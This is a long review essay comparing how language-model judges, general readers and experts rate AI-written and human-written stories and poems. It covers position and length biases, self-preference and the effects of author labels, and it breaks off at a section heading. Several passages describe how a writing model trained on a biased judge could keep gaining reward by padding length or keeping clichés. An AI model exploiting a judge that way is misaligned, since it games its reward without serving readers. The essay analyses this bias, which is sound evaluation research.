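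A model's writing might resemble the writing it rates highly even if no judge rewarded it, simply because the same network produces both the writing and the ratings and learned both from largely the same texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers some evidence against this explanation, because post-training changed how the models wrote far more reliably than it changed their preference for predictable writing when judging. A model's style can therefore change while its preferences stay nearly the same, so the two won't necessarily match.

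The same result raises a difficulty for Heilig. Post-training generally made the models' stories more predictable, whereas the complaint about GPT-5 is that its word choices are bizarre. Some ways of training made one model, Zephyr, less predictable, and also broke some of its stories. GPT-5's training may have had a similar side effect, whether or not a judge liked the results.

Human feedback is another possible cause. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, increased empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims in their responses. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that the version of Llama-2 with RLHF consistently rated statements as more profound than the version without it did.

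These findings suggest how a model could learn to write impressive but empty prose, and to rate it highly, without a model judge. The evidence is thin, since the change in judgment comes from one pair of small models released in 2023, and neither study tested fiction. But if human feedback did contribute, GPT-5's style came partly from something people rewarded, and the way they rated answers would be partly at fault. OpenAI could check by having versions of GPT-5 from successive stages of training write stories and rate the same new sentences. If the strange similes first appeared when model judges began supplying the reward, Heilig's explanation would be much stronger.

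## Model judges, readers and experts scoring the same texts

Heilig's tests recorded only the GPT models' scores, so they can't show whether any readers would score the texts similarly. That requires studies in which people and a model judge score the same texts. In one such study, by Tutone and colleagues, people rated 100 stories by humans and 100 by AI about equally for creativity, while the model judge gave the AI stories a perfect average score on each of six qualities.

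### One judge and 115 raters

The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It scored one quality at a time, each in a fresh conversation, so that a high mark for fluency wouldn't pull up the mark for originality. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the AI stories. The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum behind LitBench. These are the average scores out of 5 on six of the 11 qualities:

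| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People scored the AI stories reliably higher on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and their scores on the other qualities showed no reliable difference. The judge scored the AI stories reliably higher on all 11. Its gap on creativity was reliable because its scores hardly varied, but at 0.10 the gap was no larger than the people's 0.11. The judge favored the AI stories much more than people did on novelty and authenticity. On surprise, people slightly favored the human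 stories, while the judge favored the AI stories.

The 115 raters ranged from professors to people outside academia, so their average ratings mix the tastes of different kinds of readers. Nearly 65% had a university degree, and 91% were native Italian speakers. They could read the stories in English or Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read the Italian versions was comparing AI stories with human plots in Gemini's wording, which may have hidden some differences in style.

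Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human stories in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which means the judge and the raters agreed on the order of roughly two thirds of the pairs. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's scores did not predict which stories would surprise people. There were only about two ratings per story (441 in total), so even scores that matched the average reader's taste perfectly would have had a correlation well below 1.

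The judge's creativity scores also seem to reflect something different from people's. People's scores for creativity tracked their scores for novelty, originality, surprise and value most closely, while the judge's tracked elaboration most closely and were unrelated to surprise. Training a writing model on the judge's scores would probably lead it to add detail, but only if the scores differed between stories, and the judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity.

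### A preference for AI writing

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's leaning self-preference, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories. Models may instead share a preference for text written by any model. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalyzing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between those descriptions and human-written ones.

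Every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human versions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own writing averaged 1.9 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero, though an effect of up to about 4 points could have gone undetected. If the same holds for fiction, using a judge from a different company won't remove the bias. However, these were older models, and product descriptions serve a different purpose from stories.

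Some model judges show less of this preference. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores closely matched those of human raters for both human and AI texts, while GPT-4o tended to score the AI texts higher.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) found a more extreme case in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. They had model judges pick the better text in 1,120 pairs, each with one human text and one AI text, and checked the picks against labels. GPT-4o picked the labeled winner only 7.5% of the time. An AI-text detector, which doesn't measure quality, picked it every time, so the labels must always favor the human text, and GPT-4o must have chosen the AI text in more than nine pairs out of ten. Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its accuracy to 39.5%, and the newer o3 reached 67.7% without any.

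Another set in the same benchmark tests style more directly, using AI paragraphs that trained writers had edited to correct faults such as clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition. GPT-4o's choices matched the writers' judgments on 37.8% of the pairs and o3's on 41.4%, both worse than guessing. A writing model trained on such choices would tend to keep the faults that the writers removed.

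In one of the paper's examples, a model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with an AI version whose narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me." The model preferred the AI version for its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. The AI sentence states its theme openly, though it isn't especially ornate.

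The benchmark also includes 1,959 pairs of AI responses with votes from ordinary users. GPT-4o matched 55.4% of the votes and o3 59.6%, both slightly better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their own reward models on the writers' edits. The best one agreed with the writers on 72.6% of the edited-paragraph pairs but matched only 51.0% of the users' votes. Training on the writers' edits did not help predict the users' votes, although those votes may simply be noisy.

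### Short stories rated by experts, general readers and models

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) compared three kinds of raters in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of up to five sentences around three words, such as "stamp," "letter" and "send," while avoiding the obvious plot. The human writers were UK residents recruited online, who did not need experience writing fiction.

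Two experts then rated the stories without knowing who wrote them, as did 96 general readers and three models. The experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so they had less literary training than professional writers or editors. The average creativity scores, out of 5, were:

| Raters | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 general readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
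| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 |

This is strong evidence that model judges can share general readers' taste. The models and the general readers gave the human stories nearly the same score, and both clearly preferred the AI stories. The general readers also correctly guessed whether a person or an AI had written a story 81% of the time, so they can't have preferred the AI stories mainly because they mistook them for human ones.

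Ismayilzada and colleagues next looked for story features that predicted each group's scores. General readers and models gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words, with coefficients of 0.37 and 0.42, but the experts' scores showed almost no such effect. The experts gave higher scores to stories whose content differed from that of other stories written from the same three words, while general readers and models gave those stories lower scores.

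These patterns don't establish that the models and the general readers had the same reasons for their preferences. The AI stories were longer and more alike than the human ones, and the analysis didn't adjust for who wrote each story. Any group that preferred the AI stories would probably have shown similar patterns, whatever its reasons.

Each expert also rated all 431 stories, while a general reader rated about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and someone who read all of them would be more likely to notice it and tire of it. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from exposure to AI fiction rather than literary training. A model judge that scores each story separately cannot detect repetition across stories.

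The models' scores for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness were almost interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.92. General readers distinguished these qualities more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.74. Four separate scores from a model may give a writer little more information than one overall score. The three models also agreed closely with one another, so averaging their scores wouldn't have removed their leaning toward AI stories.

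General readers preferred AI stories much more strongly here than Tutone and colleagues' raters did. One likely reason is that the human stories here were weaker. Reddit users who choose to write fiction may produce better stories than online participants who write five sentences for a study. A judge that always favors AI stories will agree with general readers when the human stories are weak and exaggerate their preference when the human stories are better.

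Model judges generally agree poorly with more highly trained readers. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which verdicts by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on the creativity of stories barely correlated with experts' verdicts. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, with a kappa of 0.41, which limited how closely any judge could match them. *Literary Language Mashup* (Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with five literature professors and sixteen enthusiasts from a literary YouTube channel, and concluded that agreement was too low for models to replace people. But the professors and the enthusiasts read different texts, only six each, so the study can't show which group the models resembled more.

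### Poems sorted by where they appeared

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) found that models disagreed sharply with general readers about poems. The study used 90 poems from a 2015 study by Lamb and colleagues. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, and 30 from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem. The last 30 came from the beginners' section of an online forum, where they had received no positive comments.

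The study defined a poem's quality by which of the three sources it came from, and no panel of experts rated the poems. The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the sources, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

In the 2015 study, the correlation for general readers' quality ratings was −0.33, because they tended to rate the forum poems above those from *Poetry*. For their enjoyment ratings, it was −0.45. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87 for quality and GPT-4o reached 0.82.

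Sawicki and colleagues had the models rank 15 poems at a time, five from each source, and averaged the ranks over 100 sets. First place earned 15 points and last place 1. A perfect ranking would give the *Poetry* poems an average of 13 points, the small-magazine poems 8 and the forum poems 3. Claude's averages were 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It was very good at picking out the forum poems but less good at separating the two kinds of published poem, which is closer to what a magazine editor has to do.

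The models may also have recognized some of the poems, since work from *Poetry* could easily have been in their training data. They were told to list each poem by author and title, so a well-known name might have revealed the source. Even with an unfamiliar poem, a model could have recognized the conventions of published poetry without being able to tell a good poem from a competent imitation.

Claude also gave the *Poetry* poems the highest average score for being unlike other poems it had seen and, in a separate test, the highest average for being similar to them. This is hard to explain as careful reading. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales without saying so, Claude seems to have rated the poems much the same way whatever the question was.

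The study shows that models can match editors' broad choices, though they may do so through taste, recognition of the poems or familiarity with published style. Claude and GPT-4o preferred the kind of poems that general readers enjoyed least, which is evidence against the idea that model judges simply have popular taste. All 90 poems predate these models, so a preference for AI writing can't explain the result.

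### What training does to a judge's taste

A model could get its preferences from the text it first learned from, or from the later training that turned it into an assistant. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through that later training to see whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing as a judge.

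They measured predictability by having a language model read each story one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token's surprise was −ln(p), where p was the probability the model had given it, and a story's score was the average surprise over its tokens. Stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the untrained version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

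Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted this equation:

p(choose X over Y) = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (log length of X − log length of Y)

A negative b means the judge tends to choose the more predictable story. When the judges were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's b moved only from −0.057 before training to −0.069 after it. For a typical pair, that raised the chance of choosing the more predictable story by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's b moved in the opposite direction, from 0.024 to 0.076. With only ten story prompts, the study can't rule out a shift of about five percentage points for the pairs that differed most.

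This doesn't contradict Tutone and colleagues, whose judge gave predictable stories higher scores, because a model could have that preference before it is trained as an assistant. The preference may also be reasonable. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised Zephyr's temperature, its stories became less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing how each had been produced, and preferred the more predictable one in six.

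Training changed other tendencies more. When asked which story was more creative, the untrained OLMo-2 was less than half a percentage point more likely to choose a story if its length doubled, while the final version was about 7 points more likely. Zephyr's preference for length also grew. When asked which story was better, however, OLMo-2 increasingly favored the shorter one. Training also made display order affect both families' creativity judgments more. Swapping the two stories changed OLMo-2's probability of choosing a given story by an average of 15 points before training and 37 points after.

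An intermediate version of Zephyr, trained to imitate example answers, compared real stories with copies whose words had been shuffled. It picked the shuffled copy as more creative in 87% of pairs, but the real story as better in 88%. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual." These are small models, and newer judges may not share the problem, but GPT models' high marks for nonsense are a reason to check. A developer who rewards originality separately from overall quality could encourage incoherence.

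### Which of these habits readers share

An LLM judge's sensitivity to display order can't reflect any reader's taste, because the texts are the same in either order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four judges and 53% for the least consistent. But a writing model doesn't control where its text appears, so it can't learn to exploit this bias. If developers randomize the order or show each pair both ways, the bias mostly makes the reward less informative.

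Length is different, because a writer can always add more. General readers tend to favor longer stories, as the votes behind LitBench showed, but judges often favor length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges on general chatbot responses in several languages. When people saw a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favored length much more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favored it slightly less. With a judge like GPT-4o-mini, a writer could keep gaining reward by adding length after readers had stopped preferring longer texts.

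General readers are more likely to share the judges' preference for elaborate writing. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier studies covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict, from features such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, which of two stories the reader would prefer. They then grouped readers whose choices depended on similar features.

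One group was mostly general readers, whose choices depended heavily on sentence length, grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. The two groups gave similar weight to how predictable the wording was.

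The evidence for what general readers liked comes mainly from one of the five studies, in which 68 business students rated short film synopses by ordinary people and a small language model. The students chose the AI synopses 58% of the time. Those synopses had longer, more complex sentences and a more varied vocabulary, but scored as easier to read on a measure based on syllables per word. Experts in another of the studies chose AI stories only 2% of the time, but the alternatives were stories from *The New Yorker*, so some of the difference between students and experts may come from the quality of the human writing each group read.

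These results suggest that general readers share some of the judges' preference for detail, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, at least while the text stays easy to read. None of these studies found a group of readers that shares the judges' tendency to give nearly every AI story top marks or to choose scrambled text as the more creative. Ornate prose might score well with both judges and general readers when it adds only a richer vocabulary and a few more images, but a phrase like "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" lacks the ease of reading that the students seem to have valued.

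## Non-experts who rated AI poems above famous poets

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh compared AI poems with the work of poets such as Shakespeare, Whitman and Plath, a much stronger field than amateur stories. Their paper was titled *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The AI poems came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how readers would respond to the more ornate writing of later models.

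### Guessing who wrote the poem

Porter and Machery chose ten poets writing in English, from Chaucer in the 14th century to Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. The others were Shakespeare, Dickinson, Whitman, Byron, Samuel Butler, T. S. Eliot, Sylvia Plath and Allen Ginsberg. They collected five poems by each from an online database, excluding each poet's ten most popular poems and anything of 30 lines or more. Then they told ChatGPT to "Write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five poems it produced, regardless of quality.

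In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and said which were which. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, which is slightly worse than guessing but very unlikely to be due to chance with so many judgments. The odds that a reader would judge a poem to be written by a person were about a quarter lower for human poems than for AI poems. Still, readers agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance (kappa was 0.005), so most answers were probably close to guesses.

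Rhyme may have misled some readers. There was weak evidence that they took rhyme throughout a poem as a sign of a human author, but 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones.

The participants were general readers. About 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds didn't know their assigned poet's work at all. Those with more experience of poetry guessed no better, except that people who had seen some of the poems before did slightly better. But the sample included so few regular readers of poetry that it is a weak test of what trained readers could do.

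### Rating the poems

For the second experiment, Porter and Machery recruited 696 new readers and drew ten poems at random from the original hundred, one for each poet. The five human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, according to *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which later reanalyzed the data. The five AI poems imitated the other five poets.

Each reader scored every poem from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, including overall quality, rhythm, imagery, beauty and originality. One group was told that people had written all ten poems, another that AI had written them all, and a third was told nothing.

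| Comparison | Difference in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, AI poems minus human poems | +1.05 | 0.67 |
| Rhythm, AI poems minus human poems | +1.17 | 0.85 |
| Originality, AI poems minus human poems | +0.06 | 0.04 |
| Overall quality, "AI" label minus "human" label | −0.81 | −0.51 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 0.67 would mean that a random rating of an AI poem was higher than a random rating of a human poem about 68% of the time. This percentage resembles a win rate, although nobody in the experiment chose between two poems.

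The AI poems scored higher on 13 of the 14 qualities, all except originality. Readers who gave a poem a high score for one quality tended to give it high scores for the rest (the average correlation was 0.77), so these aren't 13 separate findings. In an analysis that allowed for differences between individual poems and readers, the AI lead was clear on nine qualities and less certain on four.

The sample was only ten poems, but each of the five AI poems had a higher average score for overall quality than any of the five human poems. If authorship made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 252 times.

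Labeling a poem as AI-written lowered its scores, whoever had written it, as such labels do for paintings and music. But readers preferred the AI poems even without labels. Chen and colleagues report that the 230 readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18.

### Why the AI poems scored higher

Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, as the Hedonic Fluency Model would predict. Each of the five had an obvious subject, such as the beauty of nature or a beautiful, sad woman. By contrast, Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" satirizes a newspaper that no longer exists, compares its readers to a field of corn and mentions a 17th-century French moralist.

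Comments from the first experiment support this. Readers explaining their guesses said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and 29 times that an AI poem didn't. They mistook the Eliot poem for AI writing most often, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, and one reader complained that "IT DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME." Readers seem to have expected a machine to write nonsense and a person to write something they would like, so they attributed human poems that baffled them to a machine.

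The ratings fit that account. Once Porter and Machery adjusted for how highly readers had rated the poems, the AI poems were no longer more likely than the human-written ones to be judged human. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, each extra point in a poem's quality rating went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the share of readers who judged it human. The link was just as strong among participants who write poetry.

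Believing that a person wrote a poem could also have made readers enjoy it more, but this effect would explain very little of the AI poems' lead. Readers who were not told who wrote the poems judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human, a gap of 6 percentage points. They rated poems they believed human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed AI. If belief caused that entire difference, it would account for about 0.06 × 0.89, or 0.05 points, of the 1.12-point lead.

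The claim about ease is harder to confirm, because the experiment didn't measure how difficult each poem was. Jen Benka, a former president of the Academy of American Poets, suggests another explanation in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*. She argues that rhyme was the only formal feature on the questionnaire that anyone could easily recognize, and that it may have tilted the scores toward ChatGPT. The AI poems' largest lead was on rhythm, which fits her suggestion. Both explanations could be true, since a regular beat and steady rhymes may also make a poem easier to follow.

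Neither explanation involves a taste for ornate writing. Here are two lines from the Plath imitation, which Smithsonian magazine printed in full:

> The world outside is cruel and cold,
> And I'm a fragile, broken yolk.

The poem has plenty of figurative language, including a cloak of darkness and a cyclone in the speaker's brain. But most of the images are familiar, and the speaker keeps saying what she feels, so the poem reads easily, like fluent prose. The obscure references were in the human poems, which scored lower.

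### Objections to the poems

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded within days of publication. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he examined all 50 AI poems and found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase among them. For example, in one of the Ginsberg imitations, art is a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope."

He also showed how narrow ChatGPT's range was. Excluding one poem it had copied, 42 of its 49 poems consisted of four-line stanzas, and almost all 49 used the simplest rhyme schemes. Davis proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the study's AI poems, about 88% of its human poems, and 85% of the 702 poems in a standard anthology.

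This undermines the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title. The poems were easy to tell apart, but Porter and Machery's readers didn't know what to look for. Davis expects that people shown five examples of each kind first would score very high, though nobody has tested this.

The criticism doesn't undermine the ratings, because a poem can be banal and still please people. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why people liked the AI poems. He considers Whitman's real poem incomparably better than the imitation, but says preferring the cheerful imitation "may be perfectly reasonable."

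His discovery that ChatGPT had copied some lines does limited damage to the findings. One Chaucer imitation is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one Dickinson imitation begins with a whole stanza of hers. In the first experiment, a reader who recognized the copied lines and called either poem human-written would have been marked wrong. But two poems out of 100 account for roughly 2% of the judgments, so counting all of those as correct would raise the accuracy to at most about 48.6%. The rating experiment used neither poem, since its Chaucer and Dickinson poems were real. It did use one of the five Byron imitations, and one of those five opens with Byron's own "She walks in beauty like the night."

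The choice of poets matters more. Davis notes that, with the possible exception of Chaucer, these writers weren't aiming for mass appeal, and that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have fared better. General readers preferred GPT-3.5's poems to some difficult poems by famous writers, which doesn't show that they prefer AI poetry to human poetry as a whole.

The second experiment also never compared a poet with an imitation of the same poet. Readers rated Eliot against an imitation of Whitman, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the poets. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection were in Middle English, and if the random draw picked one of those, the language would easily explain its low score. But Chaucer can't account for the whole result, because the other four human poems also scored below every AI poem.

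Benka questions the database, an obscure site whose owners don't guarantee that its texts are free of errors. Lasky's poems aren't on it, although the paper lists no other source. Garbled texts would be a serious problem because they would make human poems look incoherent for reasons unrelated to taste. But Benka doesn't identify an error in any poem that readers saw, so the texts are worth checking before anyone rejects the ratings on these grounds.

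### Objections to the questions and the readers

In *Technologies of Literature* (*Australian Literary Studies*, 2025), Barbour, Gelder and Sumner call the specific findings "trivial at best." In their view, people who read little poetry preferred formulaic, unintimidating poems to harder ones. They object that the readers had to judge by preselected categories, and that the study treats judgment as a tally of isolated individuals' preferences. They think people learn to judge literature within communities and institutions, which pass on norms and ways of reading.

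The categories they list, such as creativity and atmosphere, differ somewhat from the ones readers saw, because Porter and Machery created those labels afterward by grouping ratings that rose and fell together. The objection still has force, because they deliberately put only unambiguously good qualities on the questionnaire. Readers could reward a poem for being beautiful or conveying a clear theme, but not for being strange, ambiguous or worth a second reading. A different list might have narrowed the gap on particular qualities. It is less likely to have changed the overall result, since readers also answered a direct question about how good each poem was, and the AI poems led by more than a point.

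The questionnaire didn't ask how much people enjoyed a poem or which one they would choose to read again, so those answers don't directly measure the enjoyment at issue in the dispute over model judges. Someone might call a poem good because it rhymes neatly and then forget it.

The study's raters seldom read poetry, so their ratings are weak evidence of the literary merit of ChatGPT's poems, as Barbour and colleagues rightly say. But a developer who wants to know what general readers like should ask people like them.

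A taste for accessible verse is not new either. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell, many praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and disliked poems by John Donne, D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins. In the 2015 study that Sawicki and colleagues drew on, general readers likewise tended to rate beginners' poems from an online forum above poems from *Poetry* magazine. People wrote all the poems in both cases, so the preference can't have been for anything peculiar to AI.

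Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o ranked the forum poems below the magazine poems, which also reveals a gap in the case for the model judges. Porter and Machery didn't have a model rate their ten poems. If a model had ranked Eliot and Dickinson highest, it would have disagreed with general readers about the poems that people cite as proof of popular taste.

### Tests with later models

Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite preference. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews past work and reports that readers generally rated human poems above those of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The paper's experiment tested GPT-4.5 poems in Czech, which makes up a tiny share of most models' training data.

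The researchers cut existing poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 for one more stanza, which they used unedited. They compared it with the poet's own next stanza. Half of the 16 pairs came from contemporary poems, mostly in free verse, and half from classic Czech nonsense verse. The 126 native speakers, largely students and acquaintances of the researchers, each judged 16 stanzas and never saw both versions of a pair.

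Readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, almost the same as in Porter and Machery's first experiment. They did worst on the contemporary poems, at 40.2%, and about as well as guessing on the nonsense verse, at 51.4%. Their average liking rating was 2.0 for the AI stanzas and 1.4 for the human stanzas, on a five-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 4.

As in the American data, readers liked stanzas more when they believed a person had written them, with an average rating of 2.3, compared with 1.0 for stanzas they attributed to AI. Marklová and colleagues asked about authorship before asking for ratings, so suspicion of AI could have lowered the scores. But readers attributed AI stanzas to people only about 8 percentage points more often than they did human stanzas, which could explain roughly 0.1 of the 0.6-point difference in liking.

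The contemporary poems support the idea that readers like what they can follow. Readers gave GPT-4.5's continuations 2.49 for making sense and the poets' own stanzas 1.61. But GPT-4.5 often added rhyme to free verse. For example, it continued "The Jellyfish Museum," an unrhymed poem about two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of glowing jellyfish, with clichéd romantic rhymes. The Czech results therefore can't separate the appeal of rhyme from the appeal of clarity any better than the American ones can. A stanza cut from the middle of a poem may also lose more of its sense than one a model wrote to end the poem.

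The newest models in a comparable test are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, had these and four smaller models write Japanese haiku, then mixed the results with 12 haiku that had won awards in contests. The 144 readers, all students at Japanese universities, identified authors correctly 49.3% of the time in the GPT-5 questionnaires and 50.3% in the Gemini ones, compared with 67.0% for a version of Llama 2. Only 24 students saw each model's haiku, so each figure could be off by about six points.

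This time, students gave the AI and human haiku similar ratings on average across the six models, possibly because the human poems were as short and approachable as the AI ones. That would support Davis's point about the choice of poets. But the average includes some weak models, and a haiku has little room for difficulty or ornament. One of GPT-5's, for example, consists only of frost, sandal prints and morning light.

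Recent models' longer poems may be less plain than GPT-3.5's. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) had three open models imitate 11 contemporary poets, giving them two sample poems each time. The most common phrases in the poems by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B included "steam curling like" and "settle like dust," which suggests it often used similes. Its vocabulary was still narrow. Its poems contained about half as many different words as the human poems, even though they added up to more text. Readers' approval of GPT-3.5's simple quatrains may not extend to this style.

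There is little evidence from readers with more education in the humanities. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew free verse, using principles, criticism and requests for revision as in a poetry workshop. They then showed 50 humanities students and graduates three of its poems and three by established poets. The readers attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to people, a difference well within chance. Their humanities education evidently didn't help them identify the coached model's poems, but Tohar and colleagues didn't ask which poems they preferred.

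No published study appears to have had poets, editors or literary scholars rate Porter and Machery's ten poems. Davis's contempt for the imitations suggests how some such experts would respond, but he knew which poems were ChatGPT's when he judged them.

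## Short stories rated with true and false author labels

Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's before he judged them, and knowing who wrote a text can by itself change how a reader rates it. Researchers can measure this effect by giving some readers false author labels. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this with short stories in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). Marketplace's podcast episode *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (December 2, 2026) is based on their study.

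### One story per reader

News reports disagree about the design. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) says that each of the 1,682 participants read six stories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* says that each participant in the published experiment read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The abstract of an earlier version, with 1,498 participants, also says that each person read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT.

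Sears and Weisberg told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, so the label was often false. The participants, adults recruited through the research website Prolific, then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was. Each participant rated only one story, so the results compare the average ratings of separate groups, with about 280 readers per story.

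Il Foglio reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that an AI story gained a further 3% when readers believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers wrongly attributed to people.

These figures allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Suppose a human story labeled as AI gets a quality rating of 100, and that a human label adds 3 points to either kind of story:

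| Who wrote the story | Labeled as AI | Labeled as human |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

The numbers are illustrative but based on the reported percentages. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's story would still lead by 106 to 103, about half its lead when both stories have the same label. The label also mattered less than the text in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, though the two effects were closer in size there.

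Every reader saw either a human or an AI label, so the experiment can't show whether the human label raises ratings, the AI label lowers them, or both.

### What six stories can support

The large number of readers makes each story's average rating fairly precise, but three stories are too few to represent human fiction, and three are too few to represent ChatGPT's. If authorship made no difference, all three AI stories would still outscore all three human ones by chance once in 20 times. For Porter and Machery's ten poems, the equivalent figure was once in 252.

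With so few human stories, the choice of stories matters a great deal. The same readers could rate a subtle literary story and a brisk genre story very differently, and replacing one with the other might remove a 6% gap. The AI side is just as uncertain. ChatGPT has run on many models since 2022, and their fiction varies in style. A result for three of its stories may not hold for the next version, or for the same version with a different prompt.

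Appel, Malecki and colleagues used far more stories. They gave each of 100 prompts for an entertaining short story to one student and to ChatGPT. The 380 readers found the two sets about equally entertaining but ChatGPT's stories less absorbing. The absorption result contradicts Sears and Weisberg, even though students should be easier to beat than experienced writers.

Tutone and colleagues, who also used 200 stories, found no reliable difference on most qualities. Ismayilzada and colleagues used 431 very short stories, and general readers strongly preferred the AI stories to those by online participants, so the number of stories can't fully explain the results. The size of the AI advantage seems to depend heavily on who wrote the human stories and what the task allowed them to do.

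Sears and Weisberg therefore provide good evidence that general readers can prefer ChatGPT's stories to human ones on similar themes, but much weaker evidence that readers usually do. The 6% figure shouldn't be treated as a general measure of AI's advantage.

### Clearer stories

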